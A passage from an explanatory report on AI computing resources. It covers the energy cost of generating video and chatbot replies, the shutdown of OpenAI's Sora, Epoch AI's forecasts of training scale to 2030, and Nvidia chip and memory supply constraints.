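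*Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026) gives a similarly broad estimate for video. It puts the chip energy for the average clip from a commercial service in 2026, about 6.5 seconds long, at 24 Wh. Including idle chips, cooling and other overhead, storage, and training raises the total to about 100 Wh.

MIT Technology Review estimated that generating an image with Stable Diffusion 3 Medium takes 2,282 joules, or 0.63 Wh, according to Willison. Delavande and colleagues cite an older average of 2.9 Wh per image.

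| Output | Energy (Wh) | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational reply, Chung and colleagues | 0.05 | AI chips |
| Reply with long reasoning, Chung and colleagues | 1.3 | AI chips |
| Free chatbot reply, Ostrovsky | 0.6 | Reply and a share of development |
| Image, Willison | 0.63 | Generation only |
| Open-model clip, Chung and colleagues | 7.2–322 | AI chips |
| Commercial clip, Coignion and colleagues | 24 | AI chips while generating |
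| Commercial clip, Coignion and colleagues | 100 | Generation, idle time, overhead, storage and training |

Counting more than just the chips, generating a video clip uses as much energy as about 170 chatbot replies. Counting only the chips, it uses as much as nearly 500 conversational replies, or about 19 replies with long reasoning. Generating an image uses roughly as much energy as one chatbot reply.

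Energy figures for commercial models are uncertain. Coignion and colleagues took a formula for the small WAN model and scaled it down to match a published estimate for one commercial model, ByteDance's Seedance 1.5, of 102 Wh for an eight-second clip at 720p. By the same measure, Google's Veo 3 needs less than a third as much energy. None of the providers they studied disclosed the compute or energy behind a closed model. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (Kim, Yoo and Chung, 2025) likewise attributes much of the uncertainty about AI's electricity use to companies not systematically publishing energy data.

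### How many clips would use a gigawatt?

One gigawatt supplies 24 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a day. At 100 Wh per clip,

24 × 10^9 Wh ÷ 100 Wh = 240 million clips a day

The same electricity would supply 40 billion chatbot replies at 0.6 Wh each.

Coignion and colleagues estimate that the world is generating about 20 million video clips a day in 2026, or 7.2 billion over the year. They started from figures published by six providers and added their own counts for HeyGen, whose website displayed a running total, and OpenAI's Sora, whose public feed they recorded for 54 days. More than half of the known clips come from xAI's Grok Imagine.

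The resulting electricity use is 724 GWh for the year, an average of 83 megawatts. The energy is a little over twice what was used to train Grok 4, and the average power is less than 1% of the tens of gigawatts that Ostrovsky gives for all AI computing. The estimate's 90% range, 477 to 1,161 GWh, treats the chip energy per clip as exact, so the real uncertainty is wider. The total also leaves out editing tools and talking avatars. Even if it is several times too low, video generation uses a small share of AI's electricity.

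In Coignion and colleagues' main scenario for 2030, generating video clips could use 74 times as much electricity, an average of about 6 gigawatts, because people make 13 times as many clips and the clips are longer and sharper. In another scenario, with 60 times as many clips, the average reaches 28 gigawatts, but the researchers present that one as an illustration rather than a forecast.

These scenarios assume that software efficiency improves by only about 10% a year. At that rate, the average service in 2030 would use about twice as much energy for a given clip, on the same chip, as Veo 3 already does. Faster methods exist, such as *distillation*, which trains a model to achieve in a few steps roughly what another model achieves in dozens. If the small WAN model needed four steps instead of 50, its chip energy would fall from 79 Wh to about 6 Wh. Delavande and colleagues also point to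 reusing results between steps, which can cut computation by a factor of up to 1.62, and to less precise arithmetic, which speeds up generation by a factor of about 1.27.

It is uncertain how much of these savings would remain if people demand better video. Companies may use more efficient steps to offer longer clips at higher resolution. But the scenarios leave out prices and chip shortages, which would restrain a service whose computing needs grew this fast.

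### Sora and the competition for chips

OpenAI rationed Sora from its first release in December 2024. ChatGPT Plus subscribers could make up to 50 clips a month at 480p, or fewer at 720p, according to OpenAI's *Sora is here*. On September 30, 2025, the company released a new model and a social app, which it announced in *Sora 2 is here* (2025). Its only plan at the time for making money from the app was to sell extra videos if demand exceeded the available compute. A month later Bill Peebles, who led Sora, called its economics "currently completely unsustainable", according to Machine Herald (2026).

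On March 24, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. The app shut down on April 26. The Decoder's *OpenAI sets two-stage Sora shutdown with app closing April 2026* gives September 24 as the closing date for the service that let other companies' software use the model.

Computing power was one of OpenAI's stated reasons for closing its Sora video app. The company said it had to make trade-offs on products with high compute costs, according to CNN's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video app just months after launch* (2026). MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026), citing The Information, reports that chief executive Sam Altman told employees the closure would free resources for the next generation of models. Machine Herald adds that the freed capacity was to go to a new language model codenamed Spud.

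Sora was also losing its audience. Downloads had fallen 70% from their November peak, according to Machine Herald, and EMARKETER's *OpenAI to discontinue Sora app as Disney exits partnership* reports that the app had dropped from first to 126th in Apple's ranking of free apps. In *Why OpenAI killed Sora*, Field (2026) cites industry sources who said Sora lagged behind competing video models. OpenAI might well have found the chips for a more profitable product.

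Outside estimates of Sora's running cost differ widely, so it is unclear how many chips the closure freed. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI cuts Sora with $1M-a-day costs to free up resources* (2026) puts the cost at about $1 million a day, while Machine Herald cites a Forbes estimate of $15 million. Coignion and colleagues list H100 rental prices starting at $2.16 an hour. At that price, $1 million a day would rent about 19,000 chips, or 1% of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025, and $15 million a day would rent about 290,000, or 17%.

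By early 2026 the lower figure looks more plausible. Coignion and colleagues recorded about 61,000 public Sora clips a day. Even if each clip took 40 minutes of chip time, more than four times what they calculate for an eight-second Seedance 1.5 clip, the public clips would have used only about 1,700 chips full-time. Private clips, spare capacity for busy hours and training new video models would add to this, perhaps by a lot, but the total would have to be far higher to reach 17%.

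Sora's closure is good evidence that OpenAI was short of chips and gave language models priority. But the app may have used only about 1% of the company's computing power, so its closure is weak evidence that video had been holding back research. xAI and Google continued to work on video, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*. Video would compete more seriously with research for chips if it earned enough to make a company reluctant to shut it down.

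## Epoch AI's forecast that training can keep growing to 2030

Epoch AI's August 2024 report *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined how large a training run the world's chips, power and data could support. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. Such a run would use 400 times the compute of Grok 4 and 10,000 times that of GPT-4, roughly the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

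The target comes from extending the trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models of 2024, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and the compute for the largest runs had been growing 4.1-fold a year. Six more years of that growth give

3.8 × 10^25 × 4.1^6 ≈ 2 × 10^29 FLOP

Epoch AI therefore checked whether anything physical would interrupt the trend. For each of four constraints, it estimated the supply in 2030, the share one developer could get, and the largest training run that share would allow. The ranges are 80% intervals, so Epoch AI saw a one-in-five chance that the real limit lies outside them.

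| Constraint | Largest feasible run in 2030 (FLOP) | Top of range ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 100 |
| Chip manufacturing | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 50 |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | about 3,300 |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 | about 33 |

Epoch AI expected power to limit training first and chips second. The midpoint of its range for power, on a logarithmic scale, is 2 × 10^29 FLOP, the same as its overall forecast. The bottom of the range is a tenth of that. If power turned out that scarce, the trend would break around 2029, because compute growing fourfold a year increases tenfold in about 20 months.

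### Power

Llama 3.1 405B trained on 16,000 H100 chips, for which Epoch AI allowed 27 MW. The 2030 run needs about 5,000 times the compute, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers to double that, and runs to last three times as long:

27 MW × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5.6 GW

Epoch AI rounded this to 6 GW. To see whether one developer could get that much, it started from the capacity of all American data centers, about 40 GW. Growth of 15% a year, in line with utilities' and analysts' projections, would bring the total to around 90 GW by 2030. Ordinary computing such as web services would need 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the leading company had a third of that and put 80% of its share into one training run, the run would get 8 GW.

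The full range is wide, at 2 to 45 GW, mainly because AI gets what remains after about 60 GW is subtracted from total capacity. Epoch AI considered growth rates from 10% to 30%. At 10%, total capacity reaches 71 GW and leaves 11 GW for AI. At 30%, it reaches 193 GW and leaves 133 GW, twelve times as much.

Epoch AI thought a single campus might have 1 to 5 GW of power by 2030. Five gigawatts would be enough for the target only if the training run lasted about 300 days, so a developer that wanted to finish sooner would have to train across several sites.

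These figures don't include power that a determined buyer might add. Epoch AI estimated that in 2030 building and running the power supply would cost about 40% as much as the chips it served, which a company already buying the chips could probably afford. But transmission lines typically take about ten years to complete, and Epoch AI wasn't confident that spending more would speed them up. It used the growth that utilities and analysts were forecasting.

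### Chip manufacturing

The shortage of AI chips in 2024 came from bottlenecks in high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data, and advanced packaging, the step that joins the two in one unit. Silicon was not in short supply. The two million H100s expected that year needed only about 5% of the capacity of the production lines that made them at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced chips.

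Epoch AI expected chip output to grow between 30% and 100% a year, in line with plans for memory and packaging. Compounding accounts for much of the wide range in the result, because over six years 30% growth multiplies annual output by about 5 and 100% growth by 64. Epoch AI also assumed that each new chip would be faster, and that one company would own 10–40% of all the chips and use about 80% of its own chips for training.

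In the middle case, a developer could devote about 100 million H100-equivalents (with a range of 20 million to 400 million) to a run of 9 × 10^29 FLOP. The 2030 target needs fewer than 20 million for six months, so chip supply comfortably exceeds the requirement in most of these cases.

A power shortage might still be easier to fix than a chip shortage. The energy industry is less concentrated, and the United States added a net 250 GW of gas power between 2000 and 2010. Expanding chip production takes specialized equipment and labor that few companies have.

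### Data, including images and video

At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the 6 FLOP rule turns a stock of data directly into a limit on compute:

training compute = 6 × (tokens ÷ 20) × tokens = 0.3 × tokens²

Because of the square, a tenfold error in the number of tokens becomes a hundredfold error in the size of the run.

Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text after removing duplicates, some 30 times the largest known training set of the time. The formula gives 7.5 × 10^28 FLOP, which falls short of the target. Images and video make up the difference. Epoch AI put the internet's stock at around 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, and counted each image or second as 22 tokens:

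(10^13 + 10^13) × 22 = 4.4 × 10^14 tokens

Adding these to the text gives 940 trillion tokens, enough for about 2.7 × 10^29 FLOP.

The figure of 22 comes from an encoder that compresses a small image into 32 tokens. Each of those tokens has one of 2^11 possible values, while a text token typically has one of 2^16, so Epoch AI multiplied 32 by 11/16. The result is much lower than the counts in the section on video, where a single small frame took 256 tokens and each second of a Movie Gen clip took about 4,600. Epoch AI allowed for a range of 2 to 290 and described the whole conversion as extremely rough.

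Counting more tokens per second of video would raise the estimated limit, but it would not help much if the model learned little from the extra tokens. Experiments so far give little sign that video improves a model's handling of text. The visual half of the estimate is therefore weaker than the text half, which doesn't reach the target on its own.

Other assumptions widen the range. The stock of text could be as low as 100 trillion tokens, or as high as 3,000 trillion with private data. Developers may discard most of it as poor quality, or train on the good part several times. Epoch AI estimated that between 450 trillion and 23,000 trillion tokens would be usable, a fiftyfold range. Because training compute scales with the square of the data, the highest estimate for compute is thousands of times the lowest.

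Running out of data would at first only slow a developer down, because it could still train a larger model on the same tokens, at some loss of efficiency. Models can also generate training data. Epoch AI estimated that generating it would roughly double the compute for a run, but left synthetic data out of the forecast because the evidence was mixed. The forecast also left out the possibility that mixture-of-experts models, which use fewer parameters per token, could exhaust the data at a tenth of the compute or less.

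### The latency limit

With unlimited chips, power and data, a training run would still take time, because some of its steps have to happen in order. The model processes tokens in batches, and its parameters change after each batch, so one batch must finish before the next can start. Within a batch, the computation goes through the network layer by layer, forward and then back. Adding chips shortens the arithmetic in each layer, but starting a calculation and passing the results between chips takes a minimum time, called latency. This gives

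run time ≥ latency per layer × layers × (tokens ÷ batch size)

Epoch AI estimated that one matrix multiplication takes at least 13.7 microseconds, 4.5 to start it and 9.2 for communication within a server. A layer needs four multiplications in a row, and the batch passes through it twice, so the eight multiplications take at least about 110 microseconds. Epoch AI rounded this up to 120.

The other quantities depend on the size of the model. The number of tokens is 20 times the number of parameters. The number of layers grows slowly, as roughly 0.088 × parameters^0.27, a formula fitted to the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained. For the batch size, Epoch AI used 60 million tokens, the rumored figure for GPT-4. A run of nine months, or about 2.4 × 10^7 seconds, then requires

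parameters^1.27 ≤ (2.4 × 10^7 × 6 × 10^7) ÷ (20 × 1.2 × 10^-4 × 0.088) ≈ 6.8 × 10^18

The largest model that satisfies this would have about 700 trillion parameters and take about 6 × 10^31 FLOP to train. It would have about 900 layers, so each batch would take at least a tenth of a second, and training would require more than 200 million batches.

That limit is too high, because a cluster of this size would have to coordinate chips in different servers at every layer. Epoch AI estimated that this would raise latency to about 400 microseconds and lower the limit to 7 × 10^30 FLOP.

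Larger batches would again raise the limit that latency places on the size of training runs. But beyond a certain batch size, adding tokens barely improves the update, and Epoch AI could only guess how that size grows with the model, which is a major reason its estimate of the limit is uncertain. Even the low end of the estimated range is 15 times the 2030 target, so latency would become a problem in the 2030s, if at all.

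### How much power the largest run would draw

In its 2024 report, Epoch AI estimated how much power a developer could get. In the August 2025 white paper for EPRI, it estimated how much power the largest training runs would draw if compute kept growing on trend.

Since 2018, the compute of the ten largest models had grown 4.2 times a year, down from 6.7 times before that. Power had grown only about 2.2 times a year, from 22 MW for GPT-4 to about 150 MW for Grok 3. Better hardware and longer runs account for the gap:

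power growth = compute growth ÷ (efficiency growth × run-length growth)

For its projection to 2030, EPRI assumed that training compute grows 4.2 times a year, with a range of 3.6 to 4.9. It also assumed that hardware efficiency improves by 33–52% a year and that training runs get 10–20% longer each year. The lower efficiency figure averages two historical trends, 26% for a broad set of chips and 40% for the most widely used AI chips. The higher figure adds a doubling of efficiency over five years from 8-bit training.

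| Case | Compute growth | Efficiency growth | Run-length growth | Power growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI's example from past trends | 4.0 | 1.40 | 1.26 | 2.3 |
| High efficiency, longer runs | 4.2 | 1.52 | 1.20 | 2.3 |
| Middle values | 4.2 | 1.42 | 1.15 | 2.6 |
| Low efficiency, shorter runs | 4.2 | 1.33 | 1.10 | 2.9 |

EPRI drew thousands of random combinations from the three ranges and got a median of 2.6, with 80% of the results between 2.2 and 2.9. The fitted trend stood at about 80 MW at the start of 2025. Five years of growth at the two ends of the range give

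80 MW × 2.2^5 ≈ 4 GW

80 MW × 2.9^5 ≈ 16 GW

The forecast exceeds the historical 2.2 mainly because EPRI expected run lengths to grow more slowly. They had been growing by 26% a year for notable models and about 50% for frontier models, and many runs already lasted around 100 days. Epoch AI argues elsewhere that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects frontier developers to reach that point around 2027. Once a developer can't lengthen its runs, it needs more chips working at once, and so more power.

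It could also accept slower growth in compute, as EPRI acknowledges. If power kept growing 2.2 times a year and the other middle values held, compute would grow 3.6 times a year instead of 4.2. After five years, the largest run would be a little under half the size it would have reached at the faster rate. Slower compute growth seems at least as plausible as faster power growth, since the formula contains no limit on supply. Epoch AI warned that the upper end of the range might not be achievable.

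A single run would also take a larger share of the industry's power. EPRI estimated that AI data centers worldwide had about 10 GW of capacity in 2025 and could pass 100 GW by 2030, with about half of that in the United States. The largest run would go from around 1% of the total to between 4% and 16%, leaving less power for its developer's competitors.

### What could break the trend

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind and published in September 2025, extends the forecast to money and capabilities. It projects that the largest models of 2030 will use about 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025, on clusters costing hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch AI found no single compelling reason for the trend to stop before then, but discussed several ways it could.

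Growth in training could slow if investors lost confidence or governments regulated AI tightly. Epoch AI considers investment the largest uncertainty, because a shortage of money would tighten every other constraint. If new models disappointed, companies might stop paying for bigger training runs and focus on serving the models they already had.

Chips or energy could also run short. If the trend continues, the largest training run would need about 10 GW, more than almost any power plant produces, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it may be impossible to arrange more than a few gigawatts by 2030. Human-written text could run out before 2027, though Epoch AI expected images, video and model-generated data to make up for the missing text.

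Progress could also outpace the trend if AI systems took over much of AI research, because better algorithms might then raise capabilities faster than compute alone would. Epoch AI left this possibility out of its main forecast, partly because even the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, hadn't changed how fast compute grew.

### Feasible runs and profitable ones

In these forecasts, "feasible" means that the chips, power and data would exist for a developer willing to pay for them. In 2024, Epoch AI explicitly left open whether any developer would pay. It estimated that the hardware for a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would cost about $200 billion, or half that if the run lasted twice as long.

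Training at this scale could be feasible without being profitable. Epoch AI argued that the world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year, so AI that could replace even a small part of their labor would justify investing trillions. But this assumes that the larger model could do the work, and investors would need evidence that it could. Under the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, going from Grok 4's compute to 2 × 10^29 FLOP would lower the loss by about a quarter, and nobody knows how much revenue that would bring. *AI in 2030* concedes that it is unclear how much more scaling AGI would take.

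Developers don't have to commit the whole sum at once, which weakens the objection somewhat. *AI in 2030* notes that revenues at the leading companies had been roughly tripling each year, and that a few more years of such growth would match the required spending. Revenue from each generation of models can help pay for the next, so one disappointing generation could end the growth in training well before any physical limit does.

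Developers have already passed up larger runs, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the industry's pause to a shortage of chips and to more efficient ways of turning compute into performance. More data centers can solve the chip shortage, but developers may still prefer the more efficient methods after that.

The largest known AI data center now has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Running at 40% of top speed for 100 days, it could perform about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times what training Grok 4 took. Grok 4, released in July 2025, was still the largest known training run when Epoch AI summarised its findings in 2026. Companies disclose little about their training runs, so someone may well have trained a larger model since then.

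### The assumptions in late 2026

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, faster than either forecast assumed. However, Grok 4's training run is about three-quarters of the size that the 2024 trend implies for 2026. Some leading models need smaller runs, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, the Chinese news site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

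The computing power of newly sold chips is growing 2.5 times a year, within the range of 1.9 to 2.9 that Epoch AI's 2024 assumptions imply. The assumption that one training run could use about 26% of the world's AI chips looks too high for now, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had only 10–15% for all purposes at the end of 2025. Power supply has kept pace so far. The world's AI chips needed more than 10 GW by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), and developers can build a gigawatt-scale site in about two years.

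Training runs have grown little, if at all, in length. GPT-4's lasted 90 to 100 days, and Grok 4's lasted a little over 100. Data has become less of a worry as developers train models on output from models, a source that Epoch AI left out of its 2024 forecast. The latency limit remains untested, because the largest known run would have to be 6,000 times larger to reach the low end of the estimated range for that limit. Investors have kept paying for the buildout.

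## Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin: what new chips add and what limits their supply

Forecasts of AI training to 2030 assume that chips will keep improving. Chips designed by Nvidia provide about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. Its last three generations are Hopper (the H100 of 2022 and its variants), Blackwell (the B200 of 2024) and Rubin, which began shipping in volume in the quarter that ended in October 2026. If AI progress depended on each generation arriving on time, a delay at Nvidia could slow the whole field.

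### How much progress depends on new generations

Better chips account for about half of the growth in computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months. Each year, developers used 1.6 times as many chips, and each chip was 1.6 times as fast.

Over five years, the improvement in chips alone multiplies compute by about ten. If chip design stopped improving, a developer could try to compensate by buying ten times as many old chips, but would have to pay for them and find the electricity to run them. Each year, the power needs of the leading machines doubled while their performance grew about 2.5 times. Without any gains in efficiency, after five years they would have needed three times as much power as they actually did.

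A delay would do much less harm than a halt. If a generation came a year late, developers would have chips 1.6 times slower than planned. With compute growing 2.5 times a year, that would set them back about six months.

Developers also keep training frontier models on older chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the last frontier model trained on it. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on Blackwell chips, and Nvidia had recorded no revenue from Rubin by the end of July 2026, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia's customers therefore made most of their 2026 advances without Rubin. Growth over many years needs new chips, but any single generation matters less than its launch publicity suggests.

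### Where the gains come from

The table compares one chip from each generation. Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can read its memory. The memory figures for the H100 and B200 come from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, and those for Rubin come from TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*.

| | H100 | B200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed with 16-bit numbers (10^15 FLOP per second) | 1.0 | 2.25 | about 4 |
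| Speed with the shortest numbers (10^15 FLOP per second) | 2 (8-bit) | 9 (4-bit) | 35 (4-bit) |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 80 | 180 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3.35 | 8 | 19.2 |
| Links to other chips (terabytes per second) | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.0 |

Halving the number of bits generally doubles a chip's speed, and the 8-bit figure for the H100 and the 16-bit figure for the B200 are calculated on that basis. Rubin's 16-bit figure is inferred from ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink*, which lists 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second for TF32, a longer format that Nvidia's earlier chips process at half their 16-bit speed. Nvidia advertises 50 × 10^15 for Rubin, but that figure counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips.

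Blackwell's top speed at 16 bits is 2.25 times Hopper's, mostly because Nvidia put two large pieces of silicon, or dies, in each package instead of one. Smaller transistors contributed almost nothing, because Nvidia used versions of the same TSMC manufacturing process for both chips. Support for 4-bit numbers doubled the top speed again, for a total gain of 4.5 times.

For Rubin, Nvidia moved to TSMC's 3-nanometer process, which has smaller transistors, and kept two dies. The 16-bit speed rose only about 1.8-fold, compared with 3.9-fold at 4 bits. More than half of the advertised improvement therefore comes from extra circuitry for very short numbers, so developers who need 16-bit arithmetic benefit much less.

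The two big contributors, smaller number formats and more silicon per package, will be hard to repeat. Common number formats have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to shrink them further. Adding silicon to each package is also getting harder. Nvidia reportedly canceled a four-die version of its next chip, Rubin Ultra, because it was too complex to manufacture, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*. The remaining ways to improve chips are smaller transistors, better designs, and faster memory and links.

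Efficiency has improved more slowly than speed because newer chips also draw more power. The next table uses the power ratings and relative speeds in Epoch AI's chip sales data, with about 1,000 watts for the B200. The ratings cover the chip alone.

| Chip | Year | 16-bit speed (10^15 FLOP per second) | Power (watts) | FLOP per second per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 0.32 | 400 | 0.8 × 10^12 |
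| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 1.0 | 700 | 1.4 × 10^12 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 2024 | 0.67 | 500 | 1.3 × 10^12 |
| Google TPU v6e | 2024 | 0.93 | 380 | 2.4 × 10^12 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 2.25 | 1,000 | 2.3 × 10^12 |

Google's smaller chip matched the B200's efficiency in the same year, so the field doesn't depend on Nvidia alone for better designs. Google's newer TPUs are also about as fast as a B200. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped roughly 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026. Together, those TPUs have the computing power of 2 million H100s, or 2.5 H100s per TPU.

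Epoch AI gives two conflicting rates for the improvement in efficiency, 40% a year and a doubling every 2.7 years. Doubling every 2.7 years is only 29% a year. From the A100 to the B200, efficiency nearly tripled in four years, or about 30% a year, so the lower rate fits these chips better. The difference matters for planning power plants, because over five years 40% a year multiplies efficiency by 5.4 and 29% by 3.6.

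Computation per dollar has improved at about the same rate as computation per watt. A dollar's worth of AI chips therefore draws about as much power as it did years ago. As long as spending on chips keeps growing, better chips won't stop the industry's electricity use from growing with it.

### Why memory matters most for inference

To generate each token of a reply, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, along with the stored intermediate results for all the text so far, as Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains. The chip can read the parameters once for several users, but it has to read each user's stored results separately.

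If a model's 100 billion parameters fill 100 gigabytes (GB) of memory and each long agent session takes up another 10 GB, one B200 can hold the model and eight sessions, while one Rubin chip can hold the same model and 18 sessions.

| | B200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions that fit in memory | 8 | 18 |
| Data to read for one token per session | 180 GB | 280 GB |
| Time to read it | 22.5 milliseconds | 14.6 milliseconds |
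| Tokens per second, all sessions together | about 360 | about 1,230 |

The B200 needs only about 0.4 milliseconds to multiply by the parameters for all eight tokens, so it spends nearly all of its time waiting for data from memory. Rubin produces 3.5 times as many tokens entirely because of its better memory, not its faster arithmetic. Higher bandwidth accounts for a factor of 2.4, and larger capacity accounts for the rest.

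An H100 can't hold this model, so an operator would have to split it across several chips. Those chips then have to exchange results at every layer, so the speed of the links between them matters too. Reading a long prompt is different, because the model can process all of the prompt's tokens together, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that the balance of arithmetic, bandwidth and memory capacity varies a lot from one kind of agent to another, so no single chip design suits them all.

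Counting FLOP therefore misses much of what makes a new chip better at running agents. In November 2026, Epoch AI published an index of inference performance that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by this index, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Better inference performance also helps training, since developers increasingly train models on text written by other models.

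NVIDIA (2026) claims a larger gain, ten times the agent throughput of its previous platform. The chip's memory accounts for perhaps a third of that, if the example above is typical. The rest would have to come from software, lower-precision numbers and other equipment, since the new platform also includes separate racks of inference chips, processors and storage. Replacing one Blackwell chip with one Rubin chip probably increases throughput by much less than ten times.

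Demand may still grow faster than these gains. Epoch AI thinks a shortage of inference capacity is likely soon, especially for agents with long sessions. It expects prices for the best models to rise and everyday users to switch to smaller ones, which are improving fast enough to match today's best before long.

### From wafer to finished chip

TSMC makes the logic dies, which do the arithmetic, about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships. Around eight weeks later, it mounts them next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. This step, called packaging, can't begin until the memory arrives from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. A shortage of any of these parts therefore delays the finished chip, even if the others are ready.

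Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC increased its packaging capacity nearly fivefold, from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to some 37,000 a year later and 70,000 at the end of 2025. The shortage eased, which shows that money and a couple of years can fix some chipmaking bottlenecks.

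Memory became the bottleneck during 2025, as chip designers built more chips and put more memory in each one. Nvidia's B300 has 288 GB, about twice as much as the H200.

The table shows how much of each component the four largest American chip designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) used in 2025 and how their spending on components changed. Other parts make up the rest of the cost.

| Component | Share of world supply, 2025 | Share of component cost, early 2024 | Share of component cost, late 2025 |
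|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic | about 12% | 14% | 13% |
| High-bandwidth memory | over 90% | 52% | 63% |
| Advanced packaging | over 90% | 19% | 15% |

Packaging and memory probably held back chip production in 2025, as Epoch AI infers from the shares of supply that went to AI chip designers. But those shares are weak evidence, because hardly anyone outside AI buys HBM or this kind of packaging, and AI chip designers would take nearly all of the supply even in a glut. Stronger evidence is that all three memory makers had sold practically everything they could produce, and that major customers reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines.

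The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Logic dies cost them only around $7 billion in 2025, so doubling the price of those dies would have raised their component bill by just 13%. They could therefore outbid phone and laptop makers for TSMC's existing production lines and didn't have to wait for new ones.

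That will become harder as AI takes a larger share. If the designers used 60% more advanced logic each year and total supply stayed the same, their share would grow from 12% in 2025 to about half in 2028. Growing supply delays this, but dies are getting larger and Rubin now shares the 3-nanometer lines with other chips. Epoch AI expects advanced logic to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years. Dir.bg's *Samsung предупреди за още по-тежък недостиг на памети през 2027 г* reports that Samsung's new plant in Taylor, Texas, should add some capacity in 2027.

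Smaller suppliers could cause delays too. In November 2026, Nvidia announced that the Taiwanese company Kinsus would more than triple the substrate capacity it reserves for Nvidia. Substrates are the boards on which finished packages sit. The full increase won't arrive until the third quarter of 2028.

### How long the memory shortage could last

Samsung has already sold its entire expected 2027 output of HBM4, the type of memory in Rubin. It expects the memory shortage to worsen that year and continue into 2028, according to CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026). Jaejoong Kim, who runs Samsung's memory sales, explained that newer kinds of HBM take more manufacturing capacity because they need larger dies with more layers of wiring, and that Samsung is already switching production from ordinary memory to HBM.

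SK Hynix expects demand for memory to exceed supply through 2030, partly because new plants take so long to build (TechRadar, *RAM 'demand exceeding supply to persist through 2030' warns SK Hynix*). It is building a $13 billion plant that won't open until 2030 (Root.cz, *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*). It has also moved up its schedule for a cluster of plants in Yongin, South Korea, by 12 years, and warned that even this would not be enough (Wang, 2026, *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*). Samsung is raising its capital spending by 62% in 2026, to $63 billion.

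Memory makers profit when investors and customers believe in a shortage, so their forecasts deserve some suspicion. Their customers' purchase commitments are better evidence. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months, and the latest increase was mostly for memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Nvidia expects to take $203 billion of this in its next financial year. Samsung's ten long-term customers have contracted for 60–70% of its production capacity.

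There is a serious case that the shortage will end sooner. By July, investors had begun to worry that record spending on data centers could lead to an oversupply of memory (Wang, 2026, *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*). Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, also raises the risk of overcapacity. A glut by 2028 seems most likely if AI companies cut their spending. Money would then be the limiting factor, and cheap memory would do little to restore the pace.

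The shortage is already changing what Nvidia builds. In September 2026 it quietly lowered Rubin's memory bandwidth by 13%, from 22 to 19.2 terabytes per second. Nvidia had been asking suppliers for memory well above the HBM4 industry standard, which would give about 16. IT之家's *英伟达下调 Rubin GPU 系统 HBM 与 NVLink 带宽，网络带宽提升* notes that the lower target should let more of the suppliers' output qualify, which could raise the number of chips. Nvidia also slowed the links between chips, which Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect* attributes to trouble keeping the signals clean at high speed.

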